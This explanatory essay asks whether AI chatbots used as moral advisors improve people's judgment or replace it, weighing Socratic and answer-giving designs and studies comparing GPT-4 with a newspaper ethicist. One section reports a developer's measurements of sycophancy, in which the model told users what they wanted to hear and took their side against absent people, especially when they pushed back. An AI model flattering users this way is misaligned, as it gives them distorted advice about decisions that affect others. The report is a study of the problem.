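# Whether AI advisors improve human moral judgment or replace it

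## What an AI moral advisor is and what counts as improvement

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Philosophers proposed such systems as a means of moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral decisions, after proposals to use drugs or genetic modification for this purpose caused much controversy. These advisors were hypothetical for some years, but people now take their moral questions to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scholars disagree about whether the advice improves people's moral judgment or only gives them answers to follow.

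Suppose an employee learns by accident that a friend at work has been padding his expense claims for several months by listing family meals as client dinners. The sums are small. She could keep quiet, talk to him, or go to their manager. She opens a chatbot, describes the situation and asks what she should do.

An answer-giving advisor recommends a verdict or an action, such as telling the employee to speak to her colleague this week and go to the manager if he refuses to correct the claims. A questioning advisor, which philosophers often call "Socratic", asks for her reasons, tests them and supplies facts, but leaves the verdict to her. It might ask whether she would stay silent if a colleague she disliked had done the same. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) distinguish both from a more ambitious project, machines that make moral decisions without human guidance.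 With an advisor, the human makes the final decision. The employee can follow the advice without thinking, follow it because it matches what she already wanted, reject it, ignore it, or ask somebody else.

### The steps of a moral judgment

Before she types anything, the employee has already done some moral work by noticing that the dinner receipts raise a question of right and wrong as well as one of bookkeeping. A chatbot that waits for questions cannot help someone who never thinks to ask, so it usually becomes involved only after this step. It can still point out things she has missed, for instance that the clerk who approves the claims might take the blame.

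Next she needs the facts, such as whether company policy allows such meals, whether the friend had an informal arrangement with his manager, and what happens to staff who know about false claims and say nothing. A chatbot can explain how expense rules and whistleblower protections usually work, and go through the staff handbook if she pastes it in. It cannot find out whether the friend had permission, because it has only her side of the story.

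Next, she has to weigh the reasons: loyalty to a friend, fairness to colleagues who file honest claims, the small sums involved, and the chance that he will lose his job. A chatbot can list reasons, raise objections and check whether she would apply the same rule to someone else. Deciding how much each reason should count is harder, and two sensible people may disagree about it. She then reaches a verdict, for example that she should talk to him first and report him only if he carries on. An answer-giving advisor can supply that entire verdict.

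She still has to act on it, face to face with someone she likes. A chatbot can draft the message or help her rehearse the conversation, but people often know what they should do and still don't do it.

Real judgments seldom run in this order. Liu and colleagues review research on two systems that compete to control a decision. One attaches learned values directly to actions, and the other estimates outcomes from the person's picture of the situation. The balance between them shifts with time, experience and task complexity. Framing also affects judgment. People judge the same harm differently depending on whether it came from an action or an omission, or on how certain the outcome was. The employee may think of her friend as stealing from the company or as rounding up what it owes him, and whichever description she types into the chatbot already contains part of her judgment.

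### Four meanings of improvement

People who say that AI improves moral judgment and people who deny it often have different things in mind.

*Assisted performance* is how well a person judges while the AI is available. Without the chatbot, the employee might have reported her friend in anger. If the chatbot leads her to check first whether he had permission, her assisted performance has improved. Researchers can measure this by giving the same cases to two similar groups of people, only one of which has the AI.

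*Retained skill* is how well she judges later, without the AI. Suppose that a year on, a client asks her in a meeting to backdate an invoice and wants an answer on the spot. Her retained skill shows in whether she sees the problem and can weigh it herself. This is harder to study because researchers must take the AI away and compare her with people who never had it, since anyone gains some experience in a year.

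She may also gain *new considerations or options*. Perhaps she had not thought of the clerk, or had not realized that she could offer to help her friend correct the claims before anyone else found out. She could gain these and still reach a verdict no better than her first.

Finally, there is *conduct*, which is what she does on Monday morning. An employer, or the friend himself, may care about little else. Experiments that only ask people for their opinion of a written dilemma do not measure conduct.

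In the expense case, one of these can easily improve while another declines. Suppose the chatbot gives sound advice, she follows it by talking to her friend, and he pays the money back. Assisted performance and conduct have both improved. But if she handles every dilemma at work this way for two years, she never has to weigh loyalty against fairness on her own, and she may be worse at it by the time the client makes his request than when she began. Liu and colleagues discuss this worry as moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to judge morally through lack of practice, though whether it happens is an empirical question.

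A questioning advisor could produce the opposite result. After half an hour of good questions, she might decide to say nothing, which most people would call the wrong answer, but she has practised giving reasons and may judge the next case better. New considerations can also do harm. If the advisor offers ten, she may seize on the one that excuses her silence, that the company is rich and will never miss the money. Or she may reach an excellent verdict but fail to act on it, putting off the conversation until the auditors arrive.

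All of this assumes some standard of "better", and the expense case doesn't come with a correct answer to check against. Almost any moral view would count a few things as faults, such as getting the facts wrong or forgetting someone who could be hurt. Beyond those, one proposal is to hold people to their own standards. Liu and colleagues examine an advisor of this type, designed by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. The user declares her moral commitments and the advisor works out what they imply, within fixed limits such as a ban on advising theft. Improvement then means that her decisions fit her declared values more closely. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that, over time, such advice will also lead her to question those values and bring her towards reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit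 together.

Liu and colleagues object that people have no stable set of values to declare. They argue that people's priorities shift with the situation and with experience, and that people need this flexibility. The objection has force in the expense case. The employee puts loyalty first on Monday, but by Friday, after the company has dismissed a junior colleague for the same offence, she thinks the rules must apply to everyone. She may have learned something that week. An advisor that held her to the priorities she set on Monday would make her more consistent, but it is far from clear that it would improve her judgment.

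### Where a chatbot's advice comes from

The chatbot she consults runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers first train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. At that stage the model only continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow the employee's question with three more like it, as on a web forum. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good replies and on grades that people or other models give to its own replies, until it answers the way they want. The company that runs the service then adds written instructions, which users normally do not see, and the model processes these together with the conversation each time it replies.

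A model's tendency towards frankness or tact, or towards recommending a private word or a formal report, comes from its training text, the grading of its answers and its instructions. People made choices about all three, though nobody has to enter a table of moral rules for the model to look up. An employer may instruct its chatbot to refer every question about misconduct to the compliance office, while the maker of a companion app may instruct the same underlying model to be warm and supportive. The employee could then get quite different advice from the two.

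*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found it in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Sometimes the model agreed that an absent person was in the wrong, on the user's word alone. The rate of sycophancy was 18% where users pushed back against the model and 9% where they did not.

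The researchers then created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users push back. The model in training wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy graded them against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. To test the result, the researchers gave the new model parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two versions, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from the new training data. If the employee objects that he is her friend and that everybody does it, whether the model keeps to its advice may depend on which version she is using.

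### How many people ask, and what they ask about

Asking AI for advice is now common, especially among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults who use the internet turned to AI for emotional or social purposes, and that 38% of this group had used it for personal advice in the past six months. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* reports that 53% of the same group, when asked a broader question, said they seek advice from AI on dealing with other people, which is roughly what the employee is doing.

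These figures cover advice in general, much of which has little to do with morality, so the Gallup figure overstates how often people ask for moral advice. In Anthropic's random sample of a million Claude conversations, about 6% sought personal guidance, and 76% of those were about health, careers, relationships or money. Ethics was a separate category, which shared the remaining quarter with law, parenting, spirituality and personal development. That category understates how often people ask for moral advice, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and many moral questions come up inside a question about a job or a marriage. The question about the expense claims, for example, would probably have gone under careers or relationships.

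In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from never to once a day or more. More religious people did so more often, as did people who often sought moral advice from other, non-religious sources. This general habit of seeking advice accounted for most of the link with religion. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it cannot show whether chatbots are adding to those other advisors or replacing them, but the heavier users generally consulted other sources too. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users wanted a verdict in more than 90% of prompts about understanding or judging themselves and others.

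### Board games and three views of moral advice

Go and chess provide a record of how superhuman advice affects the people who take it, which we can use to test hopes and fears about moral advice. Engines, programs that play these games and score positions and moves, have been stronger than any human for years, and players have studied with them throughout that time. Professional Go players made better moves after such programs appeared.

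Those hopes and fears belong to three views. The first is that an advisor should question people and let them judge, so that they form their own reasons. Defenders of advisors that give answers say that following good moral advice is already an improvement, because the friend, the clerk and the honest colleagues are all better off when the employee does the right thing, whoever worked it out. Critics of both views hold that moral advice from AI weakens the people who take it. They fear deskilling, moral deference (adopting a verdict from another source without seeing the reasons for it) and homogenization (a fall in the variety of people's judgments as millions consult the same few models).

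## The view that an advisor should question people and leave the judging to them

Suppose the chatbot tells the employee to speak to her friend this week, and she does. People who think an advisor should ask questions can agree that she did the right thing, but they doubt that her judgment has improved, because the chatbot did the judging. They think a good advisor leaves her better able to deal with the client and his backdated invoice a year later, which requires her to work out the answer about the expense claims herself.

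Later writers have built on the version of this view developed by the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. They began with the alternatives, the most extreme of which is a machine that people simply obey. They argued that people disagree about which moral theory such a machine should follow, and that its designers could make mistakes even if everyone agreed. Obeying it would also fix morality as it stood when the machine was designed. A machine built on the common values of the nineteenth century would have passed on views about slavery and the role of women that people have since rejected. Its users would either follow it on blind faith or leave their own ability to judge unused.

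Lara and Deckers also argued that a computer cannot make moral judgments at all, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity to see when something new matters. This argument has held up less well than the other objections, which don't depend on it. Today's chatbots notice morally relevant details that nobody listed for them in advance, such as the risk to the clerk who approves the claims, so the argument now has to rest on what chatbots feel rather than what they notice.

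They had a separate complaint about milder designs, in which the advisor works from the user's own values. These include Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor and one by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, in which the user ranks values from a list. Once the user has declared her values, she has little left to do. She does not need to understand how they lead to the recommendation, so without the service she would decide much as she did before. She also has little reason to revisit her values while a reliable-looking machine keeps turning them into advice. Lara (2021) points out in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that Savulescu and Maslen themselves granted that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

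### What the Socratic assistant does

Lara and Deckers wanted an assistant that starts from the user's tentative answer and questions it, without a list of values from either the user or the designer. They gave it six tasks.

The advisor checks facts, because a moral judgment based on a false premise fails, though facts alone cannot prove a judgment right. It asks what the user means by words that have several meanings. It looks for faults of logic, such as defending one decision by everyone's happiness and the next by a duty that holds whatever the consequences. A user who does this has to explain how the two justifications are connected. The advisor tests whether her judgment is ethically plausible by comparing it with the main positions in moral philosophy. It also tells her when she has moved far from common sense or the law, because strict logic can lead to foolish conclusions. It warns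 her when she is in no state to decide, for instance because she has slept badly or skipped a meal, which Lara and Deckers imagined sensors would detect. Finally, it advises her on how to carry out her decision.

Lara later proposed that the advisor also help users imagine how other people think and feel, perhaps through virtual reality. He wanted users to understand another person's perspective without necessarily sharing the emotion, because a machine that made them compassionate would be pushing a value on them. For similar reasons, he thought the advisor should not look like a human or an animal, or imitate the user's moods. Many current chatbots differ from this design in their warm and encouraging manner.

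Lara's main argument for the design is about autonomy, which he understands as self-determination. A person must identify with the values behind her action after thinking them over, and she must have the confidence and self-control to act on them. This does not require the option of doing wrong. Discussing an imaginary "God Machine" that lets people act freely except where they would cause great harm or injustice, he accepts that having fewer options need not make them less free. Someone who accepts a recommendation without following the reasoning falls short of autonomy, even if she typed in the values herself, while someone who has answered objections until she is satisfied with her own answer does better. Lara expects this exercise to teach people to decide well unaided, and trials of Socratic tutors can help to check this prediction about retained skill.

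Opponents can reject Lara's premise that moral enhancement means becoming more able to decide for oneself. On that premise, an advisor that only improved people's conduct would not count as enhancing them. When Lara discusses drugs and other biological methods, he mentions the reply that benefits to other people might make up for some loss of autonomy. He does not assess this reply, but asks whether AI could bring those benefits without the loss.

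### Being told and being shown

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, arrive at a similar design by asking how people learn from one another. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She learns that it is raining either way, but if he points, she can see for herself instead of relying on his word. They argue that moral advisors should do the equivalent of pointing, and so be "inspiration and not authority machines".

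Landes and colleagues give three reasons why people should not defer on moral matters. First, deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding, which people need for new cases. An employee who knows that she should not tolerate false expense claims, but not why they are wrong, may miss the problem with a backdated invoice. Second, people owe it to their community to help work out what is right and to question its authorities, and a person who always defers leaves this work to others. Third, virtue takes practice, so they compare taking moral advice on trust to skipping leg day at the gym.

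Another advantage of pointing is that it doesn't require expertise. For example, Rahij often jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could help in the same way without being a moral authority or even meaning what it says. Landes and colleagues suggest that advisors may also offer new ways of thinking about morality, as Go programs gave professional players new strategies.

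An advisor works as an inspiration machine only if the user treats its output as something to think through, whether or not that output is phrased as a question. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can imply a verdict, while a flat statement that steak is right because it tastes best may help someone see how weak her reason is. Such an advisor is awkward to design because the user must take it seriously enough to consider its questions, but not so seriously that she reads them as hints at the correct answer.

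Landes and colleagues aim much of their criticism at recommendations that come without reasons. Current chatbots usually give reasons, which narrows the dispute over advisors that give answers. An employee who reads a recommendation, weighs the reasons and rejects one of them is also thinking for herself.

### The expense claims as a dialogue

The employee describes her friend's claims, says she is inclined to keep quiet, and asks whether this would be wrong. Instead of answering, the advisor asks why she would keep quiet, which brings out a reason it can test. She replies that he isn't really stealing, because the company underpays him.

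The advisor asks what she means by stealing, and whether the word would cover a colleague who felt underpaid and took the same sum from petty cash. The first part of the question is about concepts, because she has to define the word, and the second is about logic, because she has to apply her definition to a similar case. She admits that she would call the colleague a thief. The advisor then asks how she knows that her friend is underpaid, and whether he might have had permission for the meals. These questions check her facts, and she has very few beyond having heard him complain about his salary.

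Next the advisor asks who else would suffer if an audit turned up the claims, and she remembers the clerk. The question gives her a new consideration and makes her see the matter from the clerk's point of view, which is the kind of empathy Lara had in mind. Now she is angry, and writes that she will email the manager tonight. The advisor mentions that many people would speak to a friend first and asks whether she has a reason not to. This tests the plausibility of her judgment against common opinion without telling her to follow it. To check whether she is in a fit state to decide, the advisor adds that she mentioned being up since five and asks whether the email could wait.

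In the morning she decides to talk to him, and to go to the manager if he has not corrected the claims by the end of the month. The advisor then asks what she will say if he laughs it off. Its last question follows a suggestion by Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, that advisors should confront users with gaps between the values they state, the values they aspire to and what they do. The advisor reminds her that she wrote in an earlier conversation that she wished she spoke up sooner, and asks why she would wait until the end of the month, so she moves the deadline to Friday.

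She made every part of this decision herself, but a reader of the exchange could have guessed after three or four questions that she would not stay silent.

### Several mentors in place of one neutral Socrates

Lara answers that suspicion by making his assistant neutral. It insists on consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts, but takes no side on what is worth valuing. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree with him that dialogue is the right method but think a neutral Socrates would be a poor partner for it. They describe the real Socrates as "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", who had a point of view of his own.

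They see a dilemma for anyone who builds a single advisor. If the advisor only helps people follow the values they already have, it respects their differences but does little to improve them as moral agents. If its designers build in a substantive moral view, users who don't share that view must either follow it or remain wrong by its standards, and the advisor becomes close to the machine that people simply obey. They argue that nobody knows enough about morality to settle which view to build in.

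So Volkman and Gabriels propose many advisors, each trained in a particular wisdom tradition, that would argue with the user and possibly with one another. There might be a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, and a single tradition could have several competing versions. In the expense case, the virtual Epictetus might ask which parts of the affair are within the employee's control. The virtual Confucius might bring up the passage in the *Analects* that says it is upright for a son to cover for his father, and ask whether she owes a friend at work anything like that. Neither advisor has to be impartial. Volkman and Gabriels compare this to science, where each researcher favours a hypothesis and the rest of the community exposes the bias. The user remains in charge, like the editor of a book she is writing with the advisors.

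They measure success by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively a person takes part in moral discussion, much as a teacher would judge a philosophy student. They thought the technology was already within reach in 2023, and cited a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own writing. With current models, a user can get a passable imitation of Epictetus just by asking for one. But if the same model plays every sage, the sages may share its tendencies and offer less variety than their names suggest.

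### Slanted questions, bad conclusions and unwilling users

Two fair questions can lead a person towards opposite choices. Asking the employee what happens to the clerk draws her towards speaking up, while asking what her friend would do in her place may draw her towards silence. The advisor has to ask one first, and she may leave before it asks the other. Some educators even consider leading people part of the Socratic method. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing a Socratic tutor, cites a definition in which the teacher "leads" a student to certain answers. A slant is also harder to spot in a series of questions than in a recommendation, which the employee can read and reject.

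Lara replies that his assistant has no doctrine to lead anyone towards. He models it on the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who acts as a midwife to other people's ideas. He would let users stop the dialogue at any time and demand the source of the information behind a question. He also objects to any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which would rule out loaded questions. These safeguards help against false information and deliberate manipulation, but they do not determine whether the assistant should ask about the clerk or the friend. Volkman and Gabriels have the better answer, because a user who knows a mentor's views can allow for its bias. Experiments are needed to find out how far chatbots steer people who do not notice.

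A user may also reason well and reach a bad conclusion. Suppose the employee believes she owes loyalty to people who have been good to her and nothing to anyone else. Her facts are right, she uses words consistently, and she expects no help from strangers herself. She stays silent and lets the clerk take the blame. The assistant can tell her that most people would disagree, but it cannot find an error in her reasoning.

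Lara considers the objection that his assistant would train people to argue for anything. He answers that requiring consistency, conceptual precision and sound evidence would rule out many widely accepted moral positions, though he accepts that several incompatible ones would remain. Volkman and Gabriels discuss a similar worry, raised by the philosopher Michał Klincewicz, that users who start with the wrong values will only become more consistently wrong. They think this worry is overstated unless people are so misguided that clarity and knowledge cannot help them, in which case those people would just have to obey the machine.

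These replies are plausible for ordinary cases. Many excuses for padded expenses depend on a vague word or a doubtful fact, as the employee's first excuse did. But the replies do not help the clerk when the user's principles are clear, consistent and callous. A defender of questioning must either let the advisor tell the user that she is wrong or accept that some people will treat others badly even after good questioning.

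The most practical difficulty is that people may not want to be questioned. Socrates's partners in the early dialogues often became tense and hostile, and Lara admits that many users would not enjoy the process. Landes and colleagues say that facing one's own inconsistencies can be infuriating. Cheng and colleagues found that users often asked for a verdict, so most would apparently rather have an answer. Even those who put up with the questions may not reflect on them. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* warns that users of chatbots that make recommendations can answer from a fixed set of strong desires. It proposes more inquisitive questions as a remedy, though these would presumably annoy users more.

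Volkman and Gabriels reply that the difficulty is useful. They say that scientists and technologists can make life easier, but a philosopher's job is to make things harder, because people gain skill by struggling with questions. Lara hopes that users will come to value the assistant's help as they would a midwife's care, but he concedes that only people who already see some value in an examined life will take part. This is a serious limitation, since people who never examine their reasons unprompted probably have the most to gain.

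*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) observes that philosophers had discussed the design of such assistants only in theory. Researchers have since tried out a Socratic persona in existing models. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave five models four personas and six dilemmas, including a whistleblowing case and a friend's guilty secret. In each conversation, the researchers described the dilemma, played a hesitant or resistant user, and then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. They rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities.

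The Socratic persona had the highest average, 5.95, against 5.64 for a "virtue exemplar" that mixed questions, sympathy and analysis. But the Socratic persona did poorly on emotional attunement, and once the researchers penalized uneven scores, the virtue exemplar scored higher, 5.36 to 4.60. The Socratic persona's high marks are weak evidence for questioning, because the rating scale gave its top score for "cognitive scaffolding" to replies that asked Socratic questions or similar ones. The study also had no real users, so it cannot show whether anyone judged better afterwards. Wu and colleagues recommend the virtue exemplar as the default. They would switch temporarily to the Socratic persona when a user asks to explore her values, and immediately stop challenging her if her safety is at risk.

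## The view that following good moral advice is an improvement

If the employee reasons badly about her friend's expense claims, the clerk who approved them may take the blame. Defenders of advisors that give answers start from people like the clerk, who are affected by someone else's decision. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) gives them some support. It argues that the point of moral enhancement is to make a good change in the world, so even a method that trains people's reasoning should eventually lead to better decisions. A person can also make better decisions without becoming a better reasoner.

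### An advisor that applies the user's own values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would track physical and environmental factors that affect its user's moral decisions, make her aware of her biases, and advise her on the right course of action. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) objects that this system is not robust enough to play a normative role in people's behaviour. The paper recommends a program that gives users moral arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, so that they would get reasons along with the advice.

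Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, worked out the idea in more detail. They think people miss relevant information, make biased judgments, and often fail to act on their own conclusions, sometimes for reasons as trivial as low blood sugar. Their advisor mainly addresses the first two problems. The user enters her moral criteria, and the software gathers information about the situation and tells her which action fits those criteria best, so its advice is conditional on her principles.

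Suppose the employee has told the advisor that she cares most about protecting people who can't protect themselves, then about honesty, then about loyalty to friends. The advisor learns from the staff handbook that the clerk is formally responsible for every claim that goes through. It also finds that staff who repay false claims before an audit usually keep their jobs. It recommends that she speak to her friend now and go to the manager if he has not repaid the money by Friday. On her own, she might have missed the clerk's liability and put loyalty first because she likes her friend. If a colleague she dislikes did the same thing, the advisor would recommend the same steps.

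This consistency is one of the main advantages an AI advisor can have over a tired human, but language models do not automatically have it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### The ideal observer

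The design borrows from a theory about what moral judgments mean. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the act would affect everyone involved, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person. Nobody meets this description, but it helps explain why people try to judge better by calming down, checking the facts and setting their own interests aside.

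Giubilini and Savulescu give their advisor the disinterest, dispassion and consistency of Firth's ideal observer. But Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer, while their advisor takes the user's own principles into account, which is why they call it "quasi-relativistic". Two employees with different principles could therefore receive different recommendations about the same dinner receipts. The advisor comes close to being an ideal observer of what the user's values require, so its advice is only as good as those values. If a user values only loyalty, it will help her act loyally.

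Fixed limits, such as the ban on advising theft, are meant to prevent the worst advice. Liu and colleagues doubt that such limits can work, because any simple rule has exceptions. A rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a rule against violence would stop the advisor from telling someone to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such conflicts can happen but expect them to be rare. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. Current chatbots handle exceptions more easily, though their training influences which ones they recognize.

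Lara and Deckers complained that such an advisor leaves the user with little to do. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would enhance her autonomy, because she chose the principles and the advice helps her live by them. They also think an answer can make her reflect. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to be more altruistic. Her advisor tells her to give away most of her disposable income, and she may do it or may realize that she does not want to be as altruistic as she thought. A surprising recommendation can prompt reflection much as a good question does, if she stops to ask how the advisor reached it.

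### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Philosophers debated moral deference before chatbots existed. Most people see nothing wrong with believing a doctor about a drug or a mechanic about brakes, but many feel uneasy about someone who believes an act is wrong only because a reliable friend said so.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that deference can be the right response when other people bear the risk. Suppose the employee does not know whether the clerk would lose their job if she reported her friend, and a colleague in personnel does know. She should ask, because guessing would expose the clerk to a risk that she could easily reduce. Enoch thinks the same holds when her uncertainty is moral. If she has good grounds to believe that someone else, even if fallible, is more likely than she is to be right about what she owes the clerk and her friend, she should follow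 that person's judgment. If she insists on working it out alone, she exposes them both to a higher risk of being wronged in order to preserve her own independence.

Alison Hills gives the best-known objection in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says she lacks *moral understanding*, which would let her explain in her own words why it is wrong and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Without it, she can't justify her choice to others, and when she refuses a steak she is not responding to the reasons that make eating it wrong. Hills objects to simply trusting moral advice, not to weighing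 it for oneself.

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that trusting others on moral questions is no more problematic than trusting them on other questions. People often ask for moral advice because a case is hard or because they suspect that self-interest or affection is distorting their view, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The employee is in this position because she likes the man she has to judge. When deference looks bad, Sliwa argues, something other than the deference explains why. An adult who had to ask whether cruelty is wrong would worry us because she did not already know, but asking would still be better than guessing. On disputed questions, the problem may be that it is hard to tell whose word to take.

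Hills accepts that testimony can pass on moral knowledge and that children have to rely on it. Enoch accepts that a person who defers is missing something, because she does not respond directly to what makes the act right. Sliwa can accept that understanding is valuable and that a bare verdict may not provide it. They disagree about how much what is missing matters when deferring would make a person less likely to treat someone badly.

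For a single urgent decision, Enoch has the better case. The clerk would have little reason to accept the blame just so the employee could practise her reasoning. The case for deferring throughout life is weaker. If years of deference made her a worse judge, as those who fear deskilling predict, she could wrong people whenever she had to decide without help. Enoch's concern for others must also include those people, so it can sometimes be a reason to prefer an advisor that teaches.

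His argument also depends on her having good grounds to think the advisor is more reliable than she is. She can judge a mechanic by whether the brakes work. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible. Even if it is, human experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicist scored each possible response on four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and chose the right response. The program looked for a rule that would explain all the choices. Because it needed one answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and could only predict what its own trainer would say. A chatbot learns from far more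 people, but the employee cannot tell from this which of them were right.

### Comparisons with a newspaper's ethicist

Researchers have mostly asked people what they think of the advice, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. All had appeared after the release of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, so Appiah's answers were unlikely to be in its training data. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style, so that differences in style would not affect how useful people found the advice.

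In a pilot study, 100 people from an online platform, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy judged advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing who had written it. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings for Appiah and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Others saw both answers and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. The preference was clearest in the online group, at 59.6%. The experts chose GPT-4 in 55.5% of cases and the students in 51.3%, but neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Only 17 experts responded, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference among them in either direction. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the same three kinds of judges to compare Appiah and GPT-4.

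The main experiment tested whether 642 people would accept advice from an AI. One group read the dilemmas without answers and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with the sources labelled and chose the AI's in 46.8%. A third group read the answers without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7%.

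Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become more willing to take AI advice once they see how good it is. However, the large jump between the first two groups is hard to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. The smaller gap between the second and third groups is better evidence because both groups answered the same question about the same texts, and only the labels differed.

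In four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were among the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. People who write to or read an advice column may want a verdict.

Other studies found larger advantages for AI. In Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, 404 people each compared ChatGPT's reply to a letter with a columnist's and rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, complete and empathetic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 people rated advice on 50 of the Ethicist's dilemmas. They rated the advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, above Appiah's on almost every measure. Meincke and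 colleagues note that some of these columns were published before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so its training data may have included Appiah's answers.

### Moral Turing tests

A computer passes a Turing test if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. A moral Turing test applies the same standard to moral judgments. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so philosophers also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are morally better.

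*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared human and GPT-4 explanations of why ten acts, including an armed robbery and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation for each act, and the human explanations were the best from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates. A sample of 286 American adults compared each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They judged the writer of GPT-4's explanations to be more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and a better person, and they agreed with those explanations more. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. Only seven participants guessed that an AI was involved.

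The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one text in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of the participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary test after doing well on the comparative one. Many said they had recognized its answers by their word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to this study, attributes the high ratings to style. This is a serious objection to the comparison with undergraduates, who answered in a few sentences, but a weaker one to the comparison with Appiah, a professional writer whose style GPT-4 was copying.

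*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined how people's guesses about who wrote an answer relate to whether they agree with it. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and 230 people judged them. Each judge guessed whether a person or a machine had written an answer, earning a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. The judges identified the source correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other.

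The judges agreed more with people on everyday questions with no moral stakes and more with the machines on the hardest moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The preference for machine answers was significant for only one of the models. Yet across all types of scenario, the judges agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written. The researchers then had a model shorten some machine answers and add typing errors. The judges found these harder to identify, and the preference for machine answers on the hardest dilemmas disappeared, but they still agreed less with answers they thought were a machine's.

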